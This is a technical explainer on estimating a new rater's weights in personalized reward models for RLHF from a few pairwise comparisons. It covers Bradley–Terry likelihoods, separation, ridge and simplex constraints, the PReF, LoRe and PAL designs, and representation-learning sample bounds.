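# Estimating a New Rater's Reward Weights from a Few Comparisons

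## What is being estimated when a new rater arrives?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is high when people tend to like the answer and low when they don't. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training step in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Normally one reward model is used for everybody. Personalized reward modelling gives each person a separate reward function, and its hardest case is a new rater who has made only a few choices.

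The data come from raters, who may be real or simulated people. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. The prompt, answers and pick together make a comparison. Raters pick an answer instead of scoring each one because scores are hard to pool. Lu and Negahban (2014) point out in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* that numerical scores vary with each person's calibration.

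A pick carries no number, so getting scores out of picks takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 95% if it is 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so only differences between rewards are meaningful.

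To train a reward model, developers typically replace a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. Each comparison then contributes a loss, which Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write as log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer is one point ahead and 1.31 when it is one point behind. Minimizing the total loss over all comparisons finds the reward function that makes the raters' choices most probable. According to Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, far more than any one person will supply.

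### Why one model fails people who disagree

Developers therefore pool the comparisons of all raters. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the drawback with an example. Suppose 51% of people prefer one of two answers to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A developer who can't tell people apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or give each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

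A pooled reward model fits that 51% with a reward gap of about 0.04. This is nearly a tie, so it doesn't describe any of the raters if they hold firm views.

Barreto and colleagues use a game to define precisely what is gained by knowing the rater. A player picks an answer, a random rater judges it, and the player scores if the rater prefers it. A player who must pick before the rater appears can't do better than 51%. One who picks afterwards can choose the answer that rater is more likely to prefer. If p is a rater's probability of preferring the first answer, this player's expected score is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over raters, which is never lower than the score from picking beforehand. With two firm camps it is 100%. But the 51% could also arise if every rater were torn, each preferring the first answer 51% of the time, and then knowing the rater wouldn't help. Pooled data can't distinguish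 the two situations. Distinguishing them requires at least a label on each comparison showing which (anonymous) rater made it. The evidence is mixed on how far real people resemble firm camps and how far they resemble torn raters.

### Shared components, personal weights

Between one reward model for everyone and a full one for each person there is a compromise. Let the raters share K functions, the reward components φ₁ to φ_K, each of which scores a prompt x and an answer y. Describe each rater by K numbers, the reward weights w. That rater's reward is the weighted sum:

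r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

Barreto, Shenfeld and Bose, each with colleagues, independently proposed this form at about the same time in 2025, under three different names. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) adopted it as the standard representation, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used the same kind of weight vector for image generation. Other successors keep the formula but obtain w differently. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a good starting value for w from many raters, while *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a trained encoder network to derive w from a new rater's comparisons.

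The reward is linear in the weights, but the components can be as complicated as a large neural network allows. Some researchers choose the components by hand. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses standard evaluation metrics, with 29 for summaries of radiology reports. Others learn the components from comparisons, so raters never have to explain what they care about.

Papers also differ on which weights they allow. Bose and colleagues require them to be non-negative and to sum to one. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, let them take either sign, so that one rater can reward what another penalizes. The difference is clearest with a single component, where non-negative weights give every rater the same ranking of answers and a negative weight reverses it. With non-negative weights, allowing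 both rankings requires a second component that is the negative of the first.

Estimation happens in two stages. In training, T raters supply m comparisons each, and the developer fits the components and all T weight vectors together. In adaptation, a rater who was not in the training data supplies n comparisons, and the developer holds the components fixed and estimates only w. Barreto and colleagues built their components on a language model with about two billion parameters, but a new rater adds only 32 numbers in the version they used for most comparisons with other methods.

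With the components frozen, the only information needed from a comparison is the difference vector d, which is the component scores of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The probability of the choice is σ(w·d), where w is the rater's weight vector. The data for estimating a new rater's w are therefore n difference vectors, one for each comparison.

The two stages correspond to two kinds of generalization, and it is easy to demonstrate one while claiming the other. Predicting a training rater's choice between new answers requires only that the components carry over to new text, because that rater's weights have already been estimated. Predicting an unseen rater's choice also requires that the components cover what that rater cares about and that n comparisons are enough to estimate the weights. Barreto and colleagues point out that Poddar and colleagues tested their earlier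 method, variational preference learning, only on raters seen in training, although it can in principle handle new people. A pooled model does neither, because it treats everyone as one person with average tastes.

### The cold start

In recommender systems, the problem of serving someone about whom there is almost no data is called the cold-start problem. Schein, Popescul and colleagues (2002), in *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, used the term mainly for films that nobody had rated yet, and noted that new users pose a similar difficulty. In the same year, Rashid, Albert and colleagues studied what to ask new users in *Getting to Know You*. They remarked that a food recommender should probably not ask about vanilla ice cream, because most people like it and the system would learn little from the answer. According to GroupLens' *Onboarding New Users in Recommender Systems*,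 the film site MovieLens used to make new users rate 15 films, which took over five minutes, and some left before they saw the home page.

The formula r = w·φ comes from collaborative ranking, the branch of this field that works from comparisons. It can be explained with a table of people's hidden scores for films, which has a row for each person and a column for each film. Lu and Negahban assumed that this table has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted mix of the same few rows. Under the same assumption, Park, Neeman and colleagues (2015) proved in *Preference Completion* that each person needs to compare only a small number of pairs, which grows slowly with the number of items. Such a table is impractical for language models because it would need a column for every possible text. Bose and colleagues put the number of possible texts at the vocabulary size (at least 32,000) raised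 to the power of the context length (at least 2,048). Shared functions therefore replace the shared rows, since they can score a text that nobody has compared before.

### Three choices by a new rater

Suppose training has produced two components that can accurately be called thoroughness and friendliness. A new rater with unknown weights w = (w₁, w₂) makes three choices, with difference vectors (2, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2).

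We first consider a rater who always picks the answer with the higher reward. By choosing (2, −1), the rater gave up one point of friendliness for two points of thoroughness, so 2w₁ − w₂ must be positive, which means the rater weighs friendliness less than twice as heavily as thoroughness. By choosing (−1, 2), the rater gave up one point of thoroughness for two points of friendliness, so w₂ must be more than half of w₁. Together, these choices imply that both weights are positive and neither is more than twice the other.

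In the choice (1, 1), the rater picked the answer that was better on both counts. This implies only that w₁ + w₂ is positive, which already follows from the other two choices, since (2, −1) and (−1, 2) add up to (1, 1).

If we draw w as an arrow, it points to 0° for a rater who values only thoroughness and to 90° for one who values only friendliness. Before the rater makes any choices, the arrow can point in any direction. The choice (2, −1) rules out half of these directions. Adding (−1, 2) leaves a wedge about 37° wide, from 27° to 63°, and (1, 1) does not narrow it further.

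Real raters are not so consistent, and under the Bradley–Terry model no direction is ever ruled out. Some directions merely make the observed choices more probable than others do:

| Weights w | Choice (2, −1) | Choice (1, 1) | Choice (−1, 2) | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 73% | 88% | 73% | 47% |
| (3, 3) | 95% | 99.8% | 95% | 91% |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 55% | 60% | 55% | 18% |
| (1, 0) | 88% | 73% | 27% | 17% |

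A rater with equal weights (1, 1) is 2.7 times as likely to make these choices as one with weights (1, 0), who cares only about thoroughness.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

The weights (0.2, 0.2), (1, 1) and (3, 3) point in the same direction and differ only in length. They rank any set of answers identically, because multiplying w by a positive number multiplies every reward by the same number. The length determines how reliably the rater follows that ranking. The rater's choices are close to coin tosses at (0.2, 0.2) and nearly certain at (3, 3). An estimate's length therefore affects how sure its predictions are, but not its held-out accuracy, which is the share of the rater's remaining comparisons whose outcome the estimate predicts correctly.

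With few choices, a rater's tastes are hard to separate from their consistency. In the bottom rows of the table, an erratic rater with balanced tastes and a steadier one who cares only about thoroughness are about equally likely to make the three choices. The table also shows the joint probability rising as the balanced vector gets longer, and these three choices set no limit on its length, which is a problem when fitting the weights. A short vector could belong to a careless rater or to a careful one whose choices look random because they depend on something the components leave out, such as brevity.

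Some papers represent the length with a separate temperature τ and use σ(w·d/τ) for the probability of a choice. Shen and colleagues note that (w, τ) and (cw, cτ) give identical probabilities for every positive c, so one of the two needs a fixed scale. They make the weights sum to one and estimate τ alongside them. The weights (1, 1) then become (0.5, 0.5) with τ = 1/2, and (3, 3) become (0.5, 0.5) with τ = 1/6. Bose and colleagues also make the weights sum to one but include no personal temperature, so their model has no separate number for how decisive a given rater is.

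Comparisons also give no information about directions they don't test. If the new rater had made a hundred choices, all with difference vector (1, 1), they would give information about the sum w₁ + w₂ but not about how it divides between thoroughness and friendliness. Shen and colleagues prove that, in general, the probability of the choices depends only on the part of w that lies in the space the difference vectors span. With 32 components and five comparisons, at least 27 independent directions go untested, and any estimate along them has to come from assumptions or from earlier raters.

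Even unlimited data from every rater would not single out thoroughness and friendliness as *the* components. Replace them with their sum and their difference. The weights (1, 1) turn into (1, 0), so a rater who valued two things equally now appears to value just one. The three difference vectors turn into (1, 3), (2, 0) and (1, −3), and the reward gaps are still 1, 2 and 1. In general, for any invertible K × K matrix R,

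wᵀφ = (wᵀR⁻¹)(Rφ)

so anyone may transform the components by R, adjust the weights to compensate, and leave every prediction exactly as it was. Shenfeld and colleagues ran into this as a practical nuisance. During training either the components or the weights tended to grow very large, which hurt later performance, and they added a penalty on the size of the weights to keep training stable. Eldagla and colleagues draw the consequence for interpretation. The data can identify each rater's reward function, but not the individual components, and a suitable R can give a component any degree of similarity to a concept such as helpfulness without altering one prediction.

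Raw weights can also be misleading when comparing people. A rater with weights (1, 0) and another with (0, 1) seem to have unrelated tastes. If we keep thoroughness as the first component but replace friendliness with the sum of the two, the same raters have weights (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which look partly opposed. This does little harm during adaptation, because training has already fixed a basis, however arbitrary, and w has a definite meaning in that basis. One exception is a penalty on the length of w, which favours different reward functions in different bases. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by penalizing the size of the combined reward direction, which is the same in every basis.

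## How are the weights computed from a few comparisons?

When the components stay fixed, estimating a new rater's weights is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The inputs are the n difference vectors d₁, …, dₙ. The outcome is "yes" every time, because each vector is the chosen answer's values minus the rejected answer's. The regression needs no intercept, since a constant added to both rewards cancels out.

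### The likelihood, its slope and its curvature

Let pᵢ = σ(w·dᵢ) be the probability that weights w give to the rater's i-th choice. The product of p₁ to pₙ is the likelihood of w, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the w that makes this product largest. Finding it means minimizing the same total loss as in reward-model training, with w as the only unknown:

L(w) = Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−w·dᵢ))

The gradient of L, which lists its slope in each of the K weights, is

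∇L(w) = −Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) dᵢ

Gradient descent takes small steps against this slope, so each comparison adds a multiple of its own difference vector to w. The multiple is proportional to 1 − pᵢ, the probability under the current weights that the rater would have chosen the answer they rejected. A choice that already had a 99% probability therefore has almost no effect, while the multiple for a choice that had a 10% probability is ninety times as large.

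The rater in the earlier example made three choices, with difference vectors (2, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). At w = (0, 0), each choice has a probability of one half. The three vectors add up to (2, 2), so the first step raises the weights for thoroughness and friendliness equally.

The curvature of L comes from its Hessian, the K × K matrix of second derivatives:

H(w) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

The curvature of L along a direction v of length one is Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·dᵢ)², which can't be negative. L is therefore convex, so any point where its slope is zero is a lowest point, and an optimizer can't get stuck in a separate dip. Barreto and colleagues count this among the main reasons for making the reward linear in the weights, because adaptation has to work reliably on very little data. With a non-convex problem, a developer would usually run the optimizer from several starting points and keep the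 result that best predicts comparisons set aside for testing, but a new rater has too few comparisons to set any aside.

The Hessian also measures how precisely the choices determine w in each direction. For our rater at (0, 0), the curvature is 2.25 along (1, −1), the balance between the two components, and 0.75 along (1, 1), their joint strength, so the three choices determine the balance more precisely than the strength. The curvature is zero along any direction that no comparison tests. Shenfeld and colleagues use the same matrix to decide which comparison to show next.

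### Why the estimate can grow without limit

Convexity rules out false minima, but L may still have no minimum. In the earlier table, our rater's choices become more probable as equal weights (a, a) grow. The reward gaps are a, 2a and a, and L has fallen to 0.0001 by a = 10. L approaches zero as a grows but never reaches it, so no finite weight vector minimizes it.

Statisticians call this situation separation: some w gives the chosen answer a higher reward than the rejected one in every comparison. Multiplying that w by larger and larger numbers then makes all the choices more and more probable. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) explains that the equivalent in ordinary logistic regression is a plane that divides all the "yes" cases from all the "no" cases. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) credits Albert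 and Anderson (1984) with the exact condition: the estimate is finite if and only if the data are not separated.

This means the maximum-likelihood estimate is finite only when the rater's choices are inconsistent. Suppose our rater makes a fourth choice, (−1, −1), picking an answer that is worse on both counts. No weights fit all four choices, and the estimate becomes finite, at about (0.42, 0.42).

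Separation is normal when there are few comparisons. If n is no larger than K and the difference vectors are linearly independent, we can always find a w that satisfies w·dᵢ = 1 for every comparison. This works whatever the rater chose, even if the rater tossed a coin each time. A model with 32 components can therefore fit a rater's first 32 choices perfectly even if its weights don't reflect the rater's preferences.

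For larger n, a counting argument by Thomas Cover gives the probability of separation for a rater who chooses by coin toss. With six components, it is 75% after 10 comparisons, 50% after 12 and about one in a million after 40. Comparisons from a rater with real preferences remain separable for longer. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) shows that when n and K are both large, the estimate switches abruptly from almost never finite to almost always finite. The boundary depends only on the ratio of K to n and on how strongly the inputs drive the choices. The more decisive a rater is, the more comparisons it takes to reach the boundary.

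On separated data, the weights an optimizer returns depend on when it stops. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that under gradient descent the length of w goes to infinity while its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, the one that makes the smallest reward gap as large as possible among vectors of equal length. For our rater that direction is (1, 1), since tilting w either way would shrink the gap in the first choice or the third. The length grows slowly because the slope of the loss shrinks exponentially as the gaps widen, so each further unit of weight takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. The result about direction is specific to plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts its step size for each parameter, can converge to a different direction.

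If the length of w grows unchecked, held-out accuracy doesn't change, but the length matters when a developer uses the reward to steer a language model. In the usual objective, which Bose and colleagues write out, the model maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. The solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/c), where c sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling w has the same effect as halving c. With an enormous w, the model would give only its highest-scoring answer, even though w was estimated from just three choices.

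### Three ways to keep the weights finite

The three designs from early 2025 deal with this problem differently.

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, lets the weights take any values and adds a ridge penalty, a charge on the squared length of w:

L(w) + (β/2)‖w‖²

(Their paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in a log-likelihood that is to be maximized, which would favour long vectors. The Hessian that they go on to use has the sign of a true penalty.) The penalty adds β to the curvature in every direction, so there is always exactly one minimum. For our rater the problem is symmetric in the two components, so both weights equal some number a, and with β = 1 the slope is zero when

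a = σ(−a) + σ(−2a)

The solution is a ≈ 0.59. Newton's method, which uses the Hessian to choose the length and direction of each step, starts at 0 and reaches 0.57 after one step and 0.59 after two. The answer depends heavily on the penalty β, with β = 0.1 giving (1.76, 1.76) and β = 10 giving (0.09, 0.09).

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, restricts w to the simplex, meaning that its entries are non-negative and sum to one. Our rater's weights are then (s, 1 − s), and the gaps are 3s − 1, 1 and 2 − 3s. L is lowest at s = 0.5, so the estimate is (0.5, 0.5). This method doesn't require choosing a penalty strength.

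The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues also has free weights, but its adaptation loss contains no penalty. The estimate stays finite because the optimizer stops. In their main experiments, it made about 384 updates per new rater with a learning rate of 0.00001. On separated data, this procedure has no single right answer, because the result depends on where the optimizer starts and how many steps it takes.

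All three rules give our rater equal weights because the example is symmetric. They differ along the way, and they differ at the end if the rater makes the opposite third choice:

| Difference vectors so far | Free weights, ridge penalty of 1 | Simplex weights |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (0.47, −0.24) | (1, 0) |
| (2, −1), (1, 1) | (0.72, 0.10) | (1, 0) |
| (2, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 2) | (0.59, 0.59) | (0.5, 0.5) |
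| (2, −1), (1, 1), (1, −2) | (0.83, −0.22) | (1, 0) |

Without a penalty or a constraint, none of the four rows has a finite estimate.

In the top row, a single trade-off in favour of thoroughness gives the ridge estimate a negative weight for friendliness, as if the rater disliked it. This happens because w = (1/β) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) dᵢ at the minimum, so after one comparison the estimate points along that comparison's difference vector. Simplex weights avoid this mistake by ruling out negative weights. That assumption helps when every rater values every component, but it is wrong for a rater who dislikes one.

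The bottom row is a case where it may be wrong. This rater rejected an answer that was two points friendlier and one point less thorough than the one they chose. The ridge estimate gives friendliness a small negative weight, so it favours the less friendly of two equally thorough answers. The simplex estimate allows no negative weights, so it gives friendliness a weight of zero.

Even adding the negative of friendliness ("unfriendliness") as a third component doesn't change the estimate in this example. At weights (1, 0, 0), raising the weight of thoroughness would reduce L at a rate of 0.78, and raising the weight of unfriendliness would reduce it at a rate of 0.39. But the weights must sum to one, so any weight for unfriendliness has to come out of thoroughness, which would increase L. The fixed sum therefore restricts the estimate separately from the ban on negative weights.

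The simplex constraint also limits how decisive or indifferent a rater can be. A weighted average of component gaps is never larger than the largest gap, so a rater's predicted preference can't be stronger than the strongest one given by a single component. Free weights can represent a rater who chooses at random by setting w = 0, but simplex weights can do so only if the components cancel out. Barreto and colleagues remark that the constraint "slightly restricts the expressiveness" of LoRe. The size of the restriction depends on the components, which LoRe trains under the same constraint. The K trained components represent extreme tastes, and the training raters' tastes lie between them. An unseen rater whose taste is more extreme than any component gets the closest available mixture.

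The ridge penalty doesn't rule out any rater's weights, but it shrinks every estimate toward zero, most strongly where the comparisons provide the least information. The formula for w above is a sum of difference vectors, so the estimate is exactly zero along any direction the comparisons haven't tested. In effect, this assumes that a rater doesn't care about anything that hasn't come up. Data from earlier raters can supply a better default, either through an informative prior or through a learned starting point. *One Adapts to Any* learns such a starting point and adjusts it in one or a few gradient steps. The simplex constraint has no built-in default. Where the comparisons provide no information, many mixtures may fit equally well, and the result depends on where the optimizer starts.

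### Where the components come from

So far φ has been given. In training, all three designs minimize the same loss, summed over the training raters:

Σₜ Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−wₜ·dₜᵢ))

Here t indexes the T training raters and i indexes each rater's comparisons. The difference vectors now change during training, because they are made of component scores. Bose and colleagues divide each rater's sum by that rater's number of comparisons, so all raters count equally.

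This problem is not convex, because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown components. For example, if one training rater cares only about thoroughness and another only about friendliness, one optimal solution has thoroughness as component 1 and friendliness as component 2, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping both the components and the weights gives another solution that predicts exactly the same choices. If the problem were convex, the point halfway between these two solutions would also be optimal. At that point, both components are the average of thoroughness and friendliness, and both raters have weights (0.5, 0.5), which amounts to a pooled reward model and fits these two raters worse.

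An optimizer that starts at this halfway point stays there, because the two components are identical and receive identical updates. Starting values therefore matter in training in a way they don't in convex adaptation. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, random starts made the quality of the trained model vary a lot from run to run, and training could end with uninformative weights.

Their remedy is to begin with a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of approximating a table by one of low rank. They arrange the training data as a table A with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers, and enter 1 where the rater chose the first answer and 0 where the rater chose the second. If the table held exact choice probabilities, converting them to log-odds would give a table of reward gaps with rank K, and factorizing it would recover the weights and the component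 gaps (up to the change of basis R discussed earlier). The observed entries are single choices, whose log-odds would be infinite. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore decompose A itself as a noisy stand-in:

A ≈ UΣVᵀ

The method keeps the K largest singular values, which are the diagonal entries of Σ. The starting weights are UΣ^(1/2), and the starting component gaps are Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ. The method trains the reward network to reproduce those gaps. It then adjusts the network and the weights together by maximum likelihood, with a squared penalty on the weights.

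They tested the SVD start and the penalty by training ten models with different random seeds. The results varied much more without the SVD start, particularly for new raters. Leaving out the penalty also increased the variation.

In principle, a penalty on the weights alone doesn't fix their scale. Halving all the weights and doubling all the components leaves every prediction unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter, and this could be repeated indefinitely. In practice, short training (500 or 1,000 steps) and an SVD start that splits the singular values evenly between the two sides probably prevent this. The scale also matters in adaptation. If our two components had scores twice as large, a ridge penalty of 1 would act like a penalty of 0.25 on the original ones, and the estimated reward gap in the rater's first choice would be 1.23 instead of 0.59. A value of β that suits one set of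 components therefore may not suit another.

The SVD start also requires many raters to judge the same pairs, which is not the case in most datasets of real choices. In PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and various language models, the participants' prompts don't overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues had to add choices by a language model playing the participants, with 50 simulated raters for each pair, but this still filled only about 3% of the table. LoRe and the reward-feature model need only a label for who made each comparison.

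LoRe keeps training simple by learning few parameters. Bose and colleagues freeze an existing reward model and use the 4,096 numbers it computes just before its final score. Each component is a weighted sum of those numbers. With 10 components and 1,000 training raters, LoRe has about 51,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 2.4 million for their version of variational preference learning. However, a component can only capture qualities that a weighted sum can extract from the frozen model. They describe two more flexible options, adding a small neural network on top of the frozen model or lightly fine-tuning its earlier layers, but used the weighted sum in their experiments.

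Barreto and colleagues instead trained a whole language model, Gemma 1.1 2B, after replacing its final layer with K outputs. They used ordinary gradient descent without special initialization. They also tried skipping joint training and fitting each new rater's weights to the last layer of a pooled reward model. Even with 1,024 features from that layer, this predicted hardly any better than the pooled model itself. A model that wasn't trained to tell raters apart seems to discard much of the information about how they differ.

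### How many components?

A model with too few components can't distinguish raters who differ in some further respect, but with too many, a new rater's comparisons can't reliably determine all the weights. Barreto and colleagues also warn that, during training, a model with too much capacity may turn into a collection of independent reward models, one for each training rater. The components would then be of little use for new raters because nothing would be shared between raters.

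Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of components, K, on their extended PRISM data while giving each new rater 40 comparisons. Predictions improved up to about six components and only slightly after that. The singular values of the choice table levelled off at about the same number, so they suggest choosing K from that curve instead of searching for it. They used six components for PRISM and eight for a smaller dataset, where each simulated rater had two traits drawn from seven attributes. A language model made the choices in both datasets, so these numbers reflect how simulated raters disagree. Modelling real people may take more or fewer components.

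Others have used quite different values of K. Bose and colleagues chose K by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50. Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 features, and found that with 32 or more learned components, predictions hardly got worse as the raters' tastes grew more diverse. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a later comparison of several methods, uses 16 components for PReF and 8 for LoRe, and describes both as the official defaults.

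The best value of K depends on n, so no single K is right for every rater. Forty comparisons for six weights is nearly seven per weight. Ten comparisons for 32 weights, a combination that Barreto and colleagues also tested, is so few that the weights can fit any set of choices perfectly. The estimate then depends largely on the penalty, the constraint or the stopping rule. A value of K tuned on raters with 40 comparisons may be too large for a rater who has made only five.

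### Ideal points instead of weighted sums

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from another picture of taste, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. A rater has an ideal point in some space, and the closer an answer lies to it, the better the rater likes the answer. In the version called PAL-A, the reward is in effect the negative squared distance

r(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a)‖²

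where f is a shared mapping and a is the rater's ideal point. To share information between raters, PAL-A builds every ideal point from K prototypes, a = w₁p₁ + … + w_Kp_K, with w on the simplex. A new rater again needs only a weight vector. With two prototypes, a number that Chen and colleagues used in some of their experiments, the weights have to sum to one, so there is a single number to estimate.

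With an ideal point, a rater can prefer a moderate amount of a quality to either more or less of it. Suppose answers differ only in their length t, measured in hundreds of words, and the prototypes are at 2 and 8. A rater with weights (0.5, 0.5) has an ideal length of 500 words and prefers it to both 300 and 800. If length were the only component of a weighted sum, the rater would always prefer the longest answer or always the shortest.

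The difference is smaller than it looks, though. Expanding the square gives

−(t − a)² = −t² + 2at − a²

The last term is the same for every answer and cancels in a comparison. This leaves a weighted sum of t² and t, in which the weight of t² is −1 for everyone and only the weight of t is personal. Chen and colleagues use the same expansion in their theoretical analysis, for any linear f. Adaptation is then still a convex logistic regression, with a fixed extra term in each reward gap. But their working models use a two-layer neural network for f, so f(a) is no longer linear in the weights and convexity is no longer guaranteed.

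A second version, PAL-B, lets the ideal depend on the prompt. Each prototype is a function g_k that maps a prompt to a direction, and the reward is the inner product of f(y) with the rater's mixture of those directions. This is a weighted sum of the components φ_k(x, y) = f(y)·g_k(x), so PAL-B is a special case of LoRe, as Bose and colleagues point out. Fitting a new rater's weights is convex for the same reason as in LoRe. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default and say that PAL-A may take more engineering effort to train well.

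Both versions restrict the weights to the simplex, so neither can represent a rater whose ideal lies outside the range of the prototypes. If a rater's ideal answer has 1,000 words, the nearest ideal available from the two prototypes is 800. This often makes no difference, since either ideal favours 500 words over 300. But between 700 words and 1,200, the rater would choose 1,200, while the fitted model predicts 700. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails to generalize to new raters outside the span of its prototypes, and propose continuing to learn new prototypes as such raters arrive.

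## How many comparisons and how many earlier raters does the theory require?

A developer can mispredict a new rater's choices because the estimate of that rater's weights is poor, or because the training raters supplied too little data to learn good components. More comparisons from the new rater improve only the weight estimate. Both errors are bounded by representation-learning theory, the theory about how much data it takes to learn features that many tasks share, where each rater is one task.

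Most of these results assume linear components like those in LoRe, where each component is a weighted sum of D numbers from a frozen network. Eldagla and colleagues collect the coefficients of these sums in a D × K matrix V. Let u be the D numbers for the chosen answer minus those for the rejected one. The difference vector is then d = Vᵀu, and the reward gap is

w·d = (Vw)·u = θ·u, with θ = Vw

The vector θ describes the rater's taste directly in terms of the network's D numbers. Without earlier raters, the developer would have to estimate all D entries of θ from n comparisons. If V is known, the developer only has to estimate the K entries of w.

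### Where the two terms come from

Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, and Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, worked on this problem at the same time. Both studied a version in which a rater reports a number, θ·u plus random noise, instead of making a choice. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and the true value of θ·u. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound of Du and colleagues is

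error ≲ DK/(Tm) + K/n

compared with D/n for a rater whose taste is learned alone.

Both terms follow the standard least-squares rule that fitting p unknown numbers to N noisy observations gives an error of about p/N times the noise variance. The new rater has K unknown weights and n observations. The matrix V has DK unknown entries, and the training raters supply Tm observations. Every training observation helps to estimate V, no matter which rater made it.

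The proof has to show that a low error on the training raters carries over to a new rater. It starts with the fitted model, which minimizes the squared error on the training data and so fits them at least as well as the true V and weights do. It can fit them better only by fitting noise. A model with DK + TK parameters can fit only about that many of the Tm random errors, so its average error on the training raters is about DK/(Tm) + K/m. The K/m term comes from estimating the training raters' weights, and it is at most K/n if the new rater has made no more comparisons than each of them.

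If the estimated components miss part of some direction of taste, the model predicts badly for every training rater who cares about that direction. So if the training raters' tastes cover all K directions about equally, a low average error means that the components can't be missing much of any direction. A new rater from an equally varied population therefore has about the same error as the average training rater, plus K/n from fitting the new rater's own weights.

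This argument applies to an average new rater. The first term can be up to K times as large for a rater whose taste lies entirely along the worst-estimated direction. Tripuraneni and colleagues' guarantee covers every new rater whose taste the components can represent, and its first term is DK²/(Tm). *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) later showed that the extra factor of K is unnecessary if tastes are evenly spread and each training rater supplies at least about K observations.

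### What the bound assumes

The theory assumes that the same K components fit every rater, including the new one. If the components can't capture part of a new rater's taste, that part remains as error however large T, m and n become. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) relax this assumption in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*. They apply low-rank adaptation, a way of adjusting a large model through a small number of parameters, to all the personal reward functions together, and prove sample-complexity guarantees without requiring a common representation.

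The theory also requires that extreme values of u be rare and that the training comparisons vary in every direction in which the new rater's comparisons vary. If the training comparisons have only a quarter of the new rater's variance in some direction, the first term of Du and colleagues' bound becomes four times as large. A developer would have this problem if the training comparisons were about cooking and the new rater asked about contract law.

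Du and colleagues also require more than D observations from each training rater, and no rater supplies that many when D = 4,096. Sun, Narang and colleagues (2022) point out this limitation in *Towards Sample-efficient Overparameterized Meta-learning* and prove that about DK observations in total are enough when each rater contributes about K. Tripuraneni and colleagues don't need D observations per rater either, but they assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions.

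Du and colleagues also assume that training finds the best possible V, although the training problem isn't convex. Nonconvexity may be less of an obstacle for linear components than PReF's unstable training runs suggest, because Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that every local minimum of a suitably regularized loss lies close to the true components. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) provides a gradient-based method for the same setting. Both results are for numerical responses, not choices.

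### When the training raters are too alike

The proof requires the training raters to cover all directions of taste. Suppose instead that every training rater gives equal weight to thoroughness and friendliness, the two components from earlier. We can then learn from the data how people value the sum of the two, but not how they value either one separately. A model with K = 2 will still produce a second component, but it will be arbitrary.

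Suppose a new rater cares only about thoroughness and chooses an answer that is one point more thorough and two points less friendly than the alternative. The true reward gap is 1, but a model that has learned only the sum predicts the opposite choice. Even a thousand comparisons from this rater would not fix this, because no weight on the sum can represent their taste. Tripuraneni and colleagues make the general point that a component cannot be recovered if the training tasks never use it.

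Complete agreement is an extreme case, and Cai and colleagues show how the difficulty grows on the way there. For each direction that the components span, take the average over training raters of the squared strength of their taste in that direction. Let λ be the smallest of these averages. If every θ has length one and tastes are spread evenly, λ is 1/K. The squared error in the estimated components is then about

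D/(λTm) × (1 + 1/(λm))

up to constants. The bracket is close to 1 when each rater makes many more than 1/λ comparisons.

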